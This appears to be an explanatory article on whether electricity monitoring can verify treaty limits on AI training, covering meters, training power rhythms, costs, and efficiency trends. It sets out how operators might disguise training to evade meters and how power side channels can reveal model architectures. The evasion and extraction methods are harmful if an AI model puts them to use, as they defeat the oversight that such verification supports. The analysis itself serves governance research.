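# Power monitoring of AI training: robust verification layer or coarse screen

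## What power monitoring measures and what it is asked to prove

Power monitoring is the use of electricity data to check what computation a site is running. AI governance researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce limits on training very large AI systems, including limits that rival countries might one day set for each other by treaty. Such systems run on thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw a great deal of electricity. A meter on the supply could therefore give an outsider some evidence of the work going on inside, even an outsider with no reason to trust the owner's chips, software or staff. The outsider who checks compliance is the verifier, and the party that runs the data centre is the operator. Data centres that the operator has reported to the verifier are called declared sites, and all others are undeclared.

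Many of the rules under discussion use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which duties to register, report or submit to an audit apply. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of US Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

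### Training, inference and the cost of an operation

AI chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, they process huge quantities of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. In inference, the finished model answers requests and its parameters stay fixed. The limits that have attracted most attention apply to training, while inference in the same building may be legal. Because the same chips can do either, a verifier can't tell which is happening by counting them.

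Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, so a device that draws one kilowatt for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that researchers often use as a yardstick, needs about 1 kW or slightly more with its server. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts the continuous load of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s) at about 10 MW, which adds up to about 21,600 megawatt-hours over 90 days. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a much higher range for AI training campuses, from 300 MW to 10 GW, with 2 GW facilities already partly in operation.

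The link between electricity and computation comes from the way chips work. A chip calculates by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance. Kimpson and colleagues start from the standard formula for a chip's power,

P = αCV²f + S,

where C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, α the fraction of it that switches in a given clock cycle, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and S the static power that the chip draws whether or not it calculates. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, its rate of computation is F = Nf. Putting F/N in place of f, and adding cooling and other overheads to the static term, gives

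P = rF + P₀.

Here r = αCV²/N is the energy used by one operation, and P₀ is the power the site would draw without computing. Over a month, the total energy used equals the number of operations times the average energy per operation, plus overhead. Every operation uses energy, so a large training run has to use a large amount of energy somewhere.

Using the formula in reverse, to infer computation from power, is harder because the energy per operation, r, depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying, their precision, where they sit in memory, and the voltage. A chip that spends 100 watts on arithmetic at one trillionth of a joule (a picojoule) per operation completes 10¹⁴ operations a second. At half that energy per operation, it completes twice as many with the same meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues cite component-level figures for an older generation of chips that range from 0.03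 to 100 picojoules, though these include memory access as well as arithmetic. The operator controls all of these factors, and a meter outside the chip measures only the total power.

### Three places to measure

Utility records are the data farthest from the chips. They are consumption figures held by electricity suppliers and grid operators, usually as averages over periods from minutes to months. A verifier can use them without entering the site or asking its operator, but needs the utility's cooperation. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that this limits the method where the host country is hostile.

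Grid companies also run faster instruments for their own purposes. Phasor measurement units track voltage, current and frequency at key points of the network, and point-on-wave recorders store the whole electrical waveform. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), an article for the US Department of Energy, summarises a technical report on how well these instruments measure AI loads. Phasor units reliably detect slow oscillations from large data centres, but their filtering causes them to miss or distort fast ones. Point-on-wave recorders capture both, but they produce more data than utilities can easily transmit and store.

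A facility meter measures the power supplied to a whole data centre or a large part of it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect such a meter to take around ten readings a second. A technician could clamp it around the input cable of an existing building, and the verifier would own it and guard it against tampering. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, think a few standard electricity meters might cover an entire site. Facility readings include the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, so the verifier has to estimate their share and subtract it, which adds error. The method works only at sites the verifier has found, and inspectors would have to confirm that all of a site's electricity is metered.

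The third place to measure power is beside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second in five-second recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe at about 200,000 samples a second and recorded 23.4 hours of work. The verifier owns this sensor too, but needs physical access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably have to keep monitoring on site. According to Baker and colleagues, precise readings for every chip might require redesigning the server and adding one component for each of thousands of chips.

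Both studies used a coil probe that responds only to changes in current, with a lower limit of 34 cycles a second. It records in detail how the draw fluctuates but does not measure the steady draw, so even with more samples it cannot by itself supply the total energy that a count of operations would need. A facility meter measures the steady draw but misses the fastest fluctuations. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that its power supply holds the input current for one to two cycles of the mains, which limits how fast the facility's load can ramp to roughly 50 milliseconds. Swings that take a second therefore reach the building's supply, but not the fine detail that a probe picks up at thousands of cycles a second.

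All three differ from the power counters built into the chip. These counters need no extra equipment, but software under the operator's control reads them, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could falsify the readings. The counters are a chip-based mechanism, meaning hardware or firmware on the chip that records, reports or limits what the chip does.

### Three separate questions

A verifier might want to know whether an undeclared site exists, whether a known site is training a model, or how much computation ran there. Much of the dispute over power monitoring comes from treating these as one question. Baker and colleagues separate the first two problems, hidden data centres and undeclared use of known ones, and a cheating operator will choose whichever the verifier is worse at detecting.

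If nobody has declared the 10 MW site, only utility records can help find it, and only if its load stands out from its neighbours'. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a 10 MW load is visible to the utility but blends in with other customers of similar size. At 1 MW, about 1,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the load does not distinguish the site from comparable ones, and at 100 kW nothing about its power use distinguishes it from outside.

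If an operator has declared a site and says it runs only inference, the site's size is already known and can't show whether that claim is true. The verifier needs to see how power consumption changes from second to second, which a monthly bill averages away. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for these patterns and found that it needs at least two readings a second.

In principle, a monthly energy total would be enough to estimate the amount of computation, because that amount is itself a sum. But the energy used per operation is unknown. Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements, since the fraction of its capacity in use can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. For the same problem, Kimpson and colleagues define a covert-compute bound, β, as the most hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, expressed as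 a fraction of the machine's declared capacity.

An answer to one question about AI training rarely answers another. If a rule permits small training runs and forbids large ones, proof that a site is training doesn't establish a violation, because the verifier still needs to know how much training took place. An energy total that matches the operator's declaration doesn't show that the chips spent that energy on the declared work. One researcher can correctly report near-perfect recognition of training at a metered site while another correctly objects that grid data doesn't reveal a small hidden site.

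### The rhythm of training

A power meter can help answer the second question because large training runs have a regular rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp divide a training step into a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass. When a run is spread over many chips, each chip processes its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their results. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that every chip must finish its share of the current step before any can begin the next. Thousands of chips therefore compute at the same time and then wait for the network at the same time.

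GPUs draw much less power when communicating than when computing. *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power supplies for training clusters, reports that an H100's draw falls by 80% almost instantly when communication starts. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the high-power phase as 55% to 80% of each cycle. The whole cycle takes about a second. The rate at which it repeats, called the run's iteration cadence, varies between runs with model size, hardware and how engineers have divided the work.

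Sources disagree about the shape of the wave. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which uses readings from utilities' control rooms, describes communication as a brief spike in power instead of a dip. Either shape would repeat with every iteration, and a detector looks for that repetition. The paper adds that when one job runs across several campuses, power use at all of them follows the same rhythm, even if they connect to different substations.

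The cycle in power draw also appears in field measurements. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that a year of phasor data from Dominion, an American utility, contained a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every two and a half seconds, which observers at first mistook for a grid stability problem. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) found that, on a cluster of about 100 MW, the power swings of individual chips add up to large swings for the whole data centre when a considerable majority of the chips work on a single training job. If a site divides its chips among many unrelated jobs, the chips share no common cycle, so their swings do not add up in this way.

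Inference also proceeds in steps, but their timing is irregular. Serving software groups many users' requests into a batch and adds or removes requests at every step, so the amount of work changes constantly. Each new request starts with a short burst of heavier computing while the model processes the prompt, and these bursts arrive at random. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that the power fluctuations of inference spread over a broad band of frequencies, while those of training are concentrated in a narrow line. Their reasoning is based on how serving software schedules its work, but they had no measurements from a large inference site to fit their power model to, so they had to choose the size of its fluctuations themselves. They also stress that a meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself, so any other load with a similar cycle would look the same.

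### How the proposal developed

The early history is short and mostly theoretical. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described the problem of verifying the activity of an operator who may cheat. He proposed using logs kept by the chips, records of each training run and tracking of the chip supply chain. He mentioned power only in passing, but did call for cheaper, less exact checks that could trigger the more expensive ones.

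A year later, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed energy monitoring among ten methods and classed it as one that a country can use without the suspect's consent. They proposed estimating a data centre's FLOP from its energy use, then using that estimate to judge whether the site was larger than the rules allowed. They conceded that such coarse readings "may only be capable of detecting large-scale violations". Their brief discussion moves from hidden sites to unauthorised training to operation counts without noting that these are different questions.

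In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres as a way to locate computing capacity. For checking what known chips were doing, they thought power readings would probably be hard to rely on against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if the verifier could look at the code for a while. Baker and colleagues were more hopeful in their 2025 RAND paper, which made analogue sensors, including power meters, the core of one of its six verification layers. They use "layer" to mean a set of mechanisms that together cover every part of the problem. In this layer, power meters account for the use of declared sites, while re-execution (running declared work again to check that it is what the operator said) and chip tracking cover the other parts. In 2026, experiments tested power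 readings with operators who try to hide their training.

### What would count as robust

Power monitoring is a robust verification layer if operators who know how it works cannot easily evade it and honest operators rarely trigger false alarms. It is a coarse screen if it only narrows down where to look. Each term applies to one question at a time, so a meter may be robust for recognising training but coarse for measuring how much took place.

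The word "cheaply" matters in the first test because an operator willing to spend enough can hide something from any sensor. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ask how much hiding slows training, or how much extra computation it needs to reach the same result. A method that misses some cheating can still deter it if evasion doubles the cost of training. Wasil and colleagues also want warnings to be both reliable and early, meaning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

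Researchers describe a detector by its detection rate, the share of real training that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted work that it wrongly flags. Making a detector more sensitive generally raises both. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many alarms. At 1%, a meter that classifies a site's activity every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would wrongly flag an honest operator about three times daily, and a hundred honest sites would produce nearly 300 alarms a day. This is workable for a coarse screen if each alarm leads only to a closer look at stored data, but not if each one triggers an international inspection.

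## The case for power monitoring as a robust layer

Some researchers think power monitoring could be a robust layer partly because an auditor can own the measuring instrument. Kimpson and colleagues conclude from simulated power data that a modest facility meter could be part of a verification system that "does not depend on trusting the operator". Gargiulo and Kulp similarly argue that an auditor who owns a probe beside the chip can measure the chip's current without relying on the operator's reported figures. Baker and colleagues think external devices of this kind may be the best way to make existing AI hardware verifiable.

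### Why ownership matters

Every operation uses energy, so secret work added to declared work can only raise the site's consumption. Power readings also include work that the usual count of a model's operations leaves out. For example, training software often recalculates an intermediate result because fetching a stored copy would be slower. The usual count includes that result only once, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter registers everything the chips execute.

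The verifier's sensor measures the current in the supply cable and the verifier's recorder stores the reading, so none of the operator's chips, programs or employees handle it. Falsifying the site's software logs therefore doesn't change the reading. To change it, the operator has to interfere with the meter, bring in power by another route, or change what the chips and power equipment do.

Kimpson and colleagues assume an adversarial operator who knows the detection method, its settings, the alarm threshold and the meter's specification, and controls every job in the building, but can't forge the random noise in the readings. A method that works under these conditions does not have to stay secret. This matters for a treaty, because both sides will want to examine the equipment. Baker and colleagues say that open designs are easier to test and trust but also help a cheating operator prepare,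 so they suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential.

If the operator can't edit the power readings, it can evade monitoring only by altering the workload, which slows training or requires more computation. The four strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise didn't slow the chips but needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. They measured that figure only on a small model.

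A verifier can also add a meter to an existing site. Engineers have to trade off security features inside an AI chip against its speed, and they usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor avoids the trade-off with speed, so its designers can concentrate on security and buy parts from suppliers the verifier trusts. This makes the sensor easier to secure, but Baker and colleagues note that specialised security hardware has a poor record too. They cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020, despite its high security certification.

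A verifier could also own network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. Kimpson and colleagues write that taps, like every channel other than power, require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, but Baker and colleagues class them with power sensors, as external devices that both sides can vet. The real difference is that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator hands over the key, and the most thorough version would require new networking hardware, while a power meter has none of these requirements.

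Baker and colleagues also claim less for power monitoring alone than the word "layer" might suggest. In their scheme, the verifier re-runs samples of the declared work and then looks for signs of additional, undeclared work: the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than it needs, or the fluctuations in power don't match it. They treat a simpler use of power data, classifying work as AI development or deployment, as only a supplement. Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues, later built detectors that do this simpler classification, so good results from those detectors support only that part of the scheme.

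### What metering would cost

Supporters describe the meters as modest or standard, but they don't give a price for a complete installation with its seals, inspections and staff. Prices are available for some parts. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable with a $3 sensor that took 47,000 readings a second. The facility detector of Kimpson and colleagues needs only two readings a second. Fast sampling is therefore cheap in itself, but the $3 doesn't include the recorder, and a small component beside a GPU cable can't replace a calibrated, sealed meter on a supply of several megawatts.

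An ordinary electricity meter may not be enough. The few standard meters that Baker and colleagues have in mind would measure a site's total electricity use, but Kimpson and colleagues need a meter that averages power over intervals of half a second or less to detect the rhythm of training.

The cost of equipment depends mostly on where the sensors go. At $30,000 each, the chips in a site with 10,000 H100s cost $300 million. A facility meter would add about a third of 1% to that if it cost $1 million to buy and install, which is a deliberately high guess. For sensors beside the chips, Maia and colleagues price an industrial probe at $1,500 or more, so one for every chip would cost at least $15 million, or at least 5% of the price of the chips, before any recorders or server changes. Baker and colleagues expect that covering every data-centre AI chip would take millions of devices. They suggest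 one per server rack as a compromise, with larger errors.

Labour costs are harder to estimate and could easily exceed the cost of the meter. Inspectors would have to regularly open a random sample of the tamper-evident cases with the operator's representatives present. They would also have to check the building for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and compare the readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. Baker and colleagues propose reading the logs on site, as nuclear inspectors do, so the meter needs no outside connection. Security cameras, which data centres already have, could help if they were tamper-evident.

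The cost of power monitoring depends more on the number of sites than on the price of a meter. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state breaking an agreement might spread a training run over many data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so verifiers would have to monitor even fairly small ones. They also say that physical access can often replace technical methods. Inspectors who come to seal a meter can also count chips, but only a continuous record covers what the chips do after the inspectors leave.

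Each site would also need its own calibration. Kimpson and colleagues set their alarm threshold from simulated data, and say that a real verifier would need recordings from the facility that are known to contain no training, or artificial comparison data generated from the facility's readings. The verifier might also keep a list of regular cycles that the building's hardware produces. In their experiment on a single chip, a detector using a short reference recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days, so the verifier would have to record over several sessions. It would also have to record every kind of work the operator declares. Kimpson and colleagues did not test how the effort grows for an operator with many models and changing demand.

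Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. A working system, however, would combine readings from many chips. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have an innocent explanation.

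It is therefore fair to call the equipment for a facility meter cheap. That claim is less convincing for sensors on every chip, and nobody has shown that employing the inspectors would be cheap.

### What a meter reveals

A facility meter's readings would reveal little to an operator's rivals. At ten readings a second and two bytes a reading, the meter produces about 1.7 megabytes a day. A model with 100 billion parameters, also at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. Even if every bit of the readings described the parameters, the meter would take more than 300 years to convey them. A probe as fast as Kimpson's would produce that much data in about six days, and one as fast as Gargiulo and Kulp's in under three hours.

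These figures are upper limits on what could leak, and they don't rule out the leak of small secrets. A facility meter would show when a run starts and stops and roughly how much of the site it occupies. It would also show how long each training iteration takes, which might help a rival who already knew the hardware guess the model's size more accurately.

Maia and colleagues showed that a sensor beside the chip can reveal much more. They placed theirs within millimetres of the power cable while the GPU ran a neural network on one batch of inputs. The GPU carries out the network's steps in order and idles briefly between them, so the signal drops sharply at each boundary. Maia and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise the type of each step and further models to estimate its dimensions. They then adjusted the estimates so that each layer's output fitted the next layer's input. They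 recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. They also rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from the recovered designs and trained them from scratch, and the copies performed almost as well as the originals.

The attack needs recordings from a similar GPU and knowledge of the input size. It recovers a network's architecture but not its parameters, because the signal depended on the type of operation, not the values being computed. Maia and colleagues add that sampling below 47,000 readings a second would make short events hard to capture. A facility meter samples thousands of times more slowly and sums the power draw of thousands of chips, so this attack would fail there.

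The risk of leaking a model's design is a more serious objection to probes beside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues, clamped their probes to the same kind of cable as Maia and colleagues and sampled it faster. Slower sampling doesn't easily solve the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second, but this is still close to the rate at which Maia and colleagues recovered whole designs. The model's weights may not be safe either. Kimpson and colleagues found that the values a chip multiplies can change the energy per operation by a factor of almost two, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite physical attacks on other systems that recovered a network's weights.

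Another worry is that power monitoring could expose users' text. Many language models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many subnetworks to process each token (a word or part of one). Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the choices of subnetworks alone. On 32-token sequences, it recovered 91.2% of tokens, and its ten best guesses included the right token 94.8% of the time. But Nuriyev and Kulp gave the decoder these choices directly. A spy with a power probe would first have to infer them from the current, token by token, on chips that usually serve many users at once. The result makes the choices as sensitive as the text itself, but it doesn't show that a power probe can obtain them.

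### A device that reports only a verdict

One answer to the privacy objection is to keep the readings inside a sealed device that outputs only a pass or a fail, in principle as little as one bit a day. Baker and colleagues suggest such minimal outputs for tests on an operator's confidential material, and the same approach would suit power data. The calculation is small. For each five minutes of readings, the detector of Kimpson and colleagues searches 23 frequencies across 36 overlapping slices of time, and a further test combines successive results into one decision about the run.

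Both the operator and the verifier would have to trust the device. The operator would worry that it contained hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and the verifier would worry that the operator had altered it. Baker and colleagues propose a simple, open sensor design that is the same for all parties. The operator could scan the sensors, take apart a random sample and physically limit what they transmit, while the verifier would rely on trusted suppliers and tamper-evident cases. The researchers expect these checks to be harder for the chips that analyse the data. Alternatively, the verifier could supply and run a small computer cluster in a guarded building, where the operator controls the outer room and everything that leaves it.

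Hiding the readings from the verifier also hides the monitor's mistakes. Kimpson found that a badly calibrated monitor can miss concealed training and still raise no alarm on permitted work. A verifier who receives only verdicts could not tell it from one that works. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known training runs that resemble the permitted work as closely as a hidden run would, since a monitor may flag an obvious example and miss a subtle one. When the monitor reports a fail, someone has to find out whether the cause was training or other equipment with a similar cycle. The monitor would have to keep its raw readings for that supervised inspection, so an honest operator would give up some privacy after every false alarm.

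### What rests on physics and what on assumptions

Physics supports only part of the claim that a power reading is hard to fake. Hidden computation must add to the site's energy use, but the amount of energy an operation uses can vary, and training doesn't have to follow a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues did not study training in which the chips run out of sync.

People have to create and maintain the other conditions. In their paper on hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues formally assume a trusted meter, whose reading may differ from the true draw only by random noise that averages to zero. The seals and inspections exist to make that assumption true. If batteries between the chips and the meter smooth the signal, the verifier would also need a meter closer to the chips. The detection study assumes that the building's power equipment otherwise passes the pattern on unchanged.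 It describes its claims about what an off-chip sensor would receive as predictions until someone takes readings at the chips and at an external meter at the same time.

Even a perfect meter needs trustworthy reference data. Kimpson's monitor relies on recordings of permitted work from the operator's own chip. If the operator trains a model during those recordings, the monitor can learn to accept training, so the verifier has to witness the recording. Kimpson likens this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors compare a weapon with a recorded template and the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. Calibrating a facility meter on the site's past readings raises the same problem, because only the operator knows what was running at the time. Temporary access to the operator's code, which Scher and Thiergart suggest, would supply correctly labelled examples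 but expose far more of the operator's secrets than the meter does.

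## The case that power monitoring is only a coarse screen

Even a tamper-proof power meter helps only if forbidden training uses enough electricity in one place to stand out. It may not, for three reasons. Chips and training methods keep improving, so training an equally capable model takes less energy each year. Some of the training that treaty drafters want to forbid is small to begin with. And developers have started to train models over the internet, on chips spread across many buildings. The strength of these objections depends on how much electricity a training run needs.

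### From operations to megawatts

A run's electricity use depends on how fast its chips calculate and how much power they draw. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. That is a theoretical peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The research institute Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), assumes that training achieves 30% of the peak, while Scher and colleagues assume 50%. At 40%, midway between the two, each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

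Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) rates the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion FLOP per second per watt. The chip draws about 700 watts at full speed, or about 1 kW including its share of the server's power. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW and complete 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, so each useful operation takes about 2.5 picojoules. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 290 days. The table below uses the same rates for runs of other sizes.

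| Size of run | Energy | Time at 1 MW (1,000 H100s) | Time at 10 MW (10,000 H100s) | Time at 100 MW (100,000 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 700 MWh | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 7,000 MWh | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70,000 MWh | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 700,000 MWh | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

Estimates for a real model roughly match the table. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 310 gigawatt-hours. The table's rates give about 350 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which works out to 1.26 kW and about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each chip. This is a consistency check rather than a measurement, because Epoch AI inferred the chip-hours partly from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3.

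The example probably understates what a facility meter would read. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If that share held for a site full of H100s, the site would draw about 1.75 kW per chip.

An operator can also use less power by training for longer, up to a point. When chips and methods are improving quickly, a very long run is a poor investment, since a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest sensible run as

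T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates this gives about four and a half months, though Epoch AI puts the limit nearer nine. If a treaty slowed all three, Rahman calculates, the limit would rise to about two years. Over two years, about 3,900 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations on about 4 MW. A treaty that holds back progress would therefore give a violator a reason to train slowly, at a power level that is harder to notice.

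### Efficiency gains

Chips do more work per watt each year. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of AI hardware is currently improving by roughly 40% a year. It found 26% for a broader set of chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 34% for the leading AI supercomputers. At 40% a year, chips would be 5.4 times as efficient after five years, so the 290-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.9 MW instead of 10 MW, and a 29-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 190 kW instead of 1 MW. At 26% a year, the larger run would need about 3 MW.

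Developers can also save energy by calculating with less precise numbers. According to Rahman's figures, an H100 calculates twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by changing formats. But the change does reduce the energy used per counted operation, so the meter records less energy for the same count.

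Better training methods matter even more. Rahman uses an estimate that the efficiency of pretraining algorithms triples every year. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, not the energy each operation uses. If the trend continued for five years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Combined with a 40% annual gain in hardware efficiency, this would cut the energy about 1,300-fold. The operator could then replace the 10 MW run with one that drew about 8 kW for the same 290 days.

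That should not be read as a forecast, because it assumes that the tripling continues for five more years and that methods developed on the largest models work equally well in much smaller runs. A treaty might also slow the research. Rahman assumes that under strict limits, software would improve by 50% a year and hardware performance per dollar by 6%. If energy efficiency also improved by only 6% a year, the combined gain from software and energy efficiency over five years would be about tenfold, and the run would still need 1 MW.

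Even the slower trend is a problem for a fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable, potentially much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangers. Each time it falls, the verifier has to detect a smaller electrical load.

The usual reply is that developers have used these gains to train larger models rather than to save electricity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) shows the computation behind frontier language models growing fivefold each year. The power needed to train one has grown more slowly, by about 2.2 times a year, because chips have improved and runs have become longer. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview from July 2026, Ostrovsky likewise says that the power needed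 for training has roughly doubled every year. Epoch AI and the electricity research organisation EPRI forecast that the largest runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

Individual sites are growing too. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The ratio between these rates matches the 40% annual gain in efficiency, so builders have used better chips to get more computation and have still bought more power every year.

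This answer works well if the rule targets the largest developers. A company competing to train the most capable model will need a site that no utility could overlook, and a duty to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would apply to that company. The answer is weaker for a treaty with a fixed ceiling, because the treaty would stop the growth that makes the largest runs easy to detect. The verifier would then have to look for the smallest run that breaks the rule, and efficiency gains make that run harder to detect.

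As sites grow, small violations also become easier to fit inside them. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the rate in the example, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 0.1% of its capacity.

### Small but dangerous runs

How conspicuous a forbidden training run would be depends heavily on where a treaty sets its limit, and proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴. *How to Catch a GPU* compares this with three other plans. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the ban at 10²⁵, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would set it at 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists stricter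 limits of 10²³, proposed by Bilge, and 10²¹, proposed by Miotti and Wasil.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 100 MW for most of a year, which would be hard to hide from a utility. A month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10 MW, which a utility would see but could mistake for another large customer's load. A month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1 MW. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs one H100 for a month and uses about 24 kilowatt-hours a day, less than the 29 that Ostrovsky gives for an average American household. Electricity records could therefore support the most permissive of these treaties and still be useless for the strictest.

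Scher and colleagues justify their strict limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also point out that several models near the frontier in late 2025 used only a little more training compute than their limit allows, citing estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Ten thousand H100s could complete either training run in about two weeks.

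Some proposals also limit computing speed, which power monitoring is better suited to check. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters that can exceed 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁰. At the H100's peak speed, these limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips, or 10 MW and 100 MW. Power is also a rate, so the verifier can compare a site's load with the limit without knowing how long any run lasted. However, more efficient chips would still reach a given speed with less power.

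The problem gets harder after pretraining, because developers can improve an existing model with much less computation. In fine-tuning, they continue its training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on 14.8 billion, or 1.3% as many. Using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning needed about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s drawing about 16 kW could supply in under two weeks.

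This short second stage turned a model that could only continue a text into one that follows instructions. The chat model scored 64.7% on an instruction-following test and 26.3% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% and 10.7% for Meta's older Llama-2-70B-Chat. It did worse than the Meta model on some reasoning tests. Lidin and colleagues don't give the model's scores on these tests before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of its ability came from that stage.

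Reinforcement learning improves a model by having it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts and reinforcing whatever led to the better ones. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference. The largest reinforcement-learning run over the internet that Epoch AI found in 2025 was INTELLECT-2, in which the company Prime Intellect improved an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computation as those that adjusted the model. A verifier who divides a site's work into training and inference might therefore see mostly inference.

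The chip industry also claims its largest efficiency gains for inference. NVIDIA says in *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* that its Blackwell chips produce up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as chips of the H100's generation when running DeepSeek-R1. That is a manufacturer's best case for one model, and it doesn't apply to pretraining. But even a fraction of that gain would noticeably reduce the electricity used for reinforcement learning.

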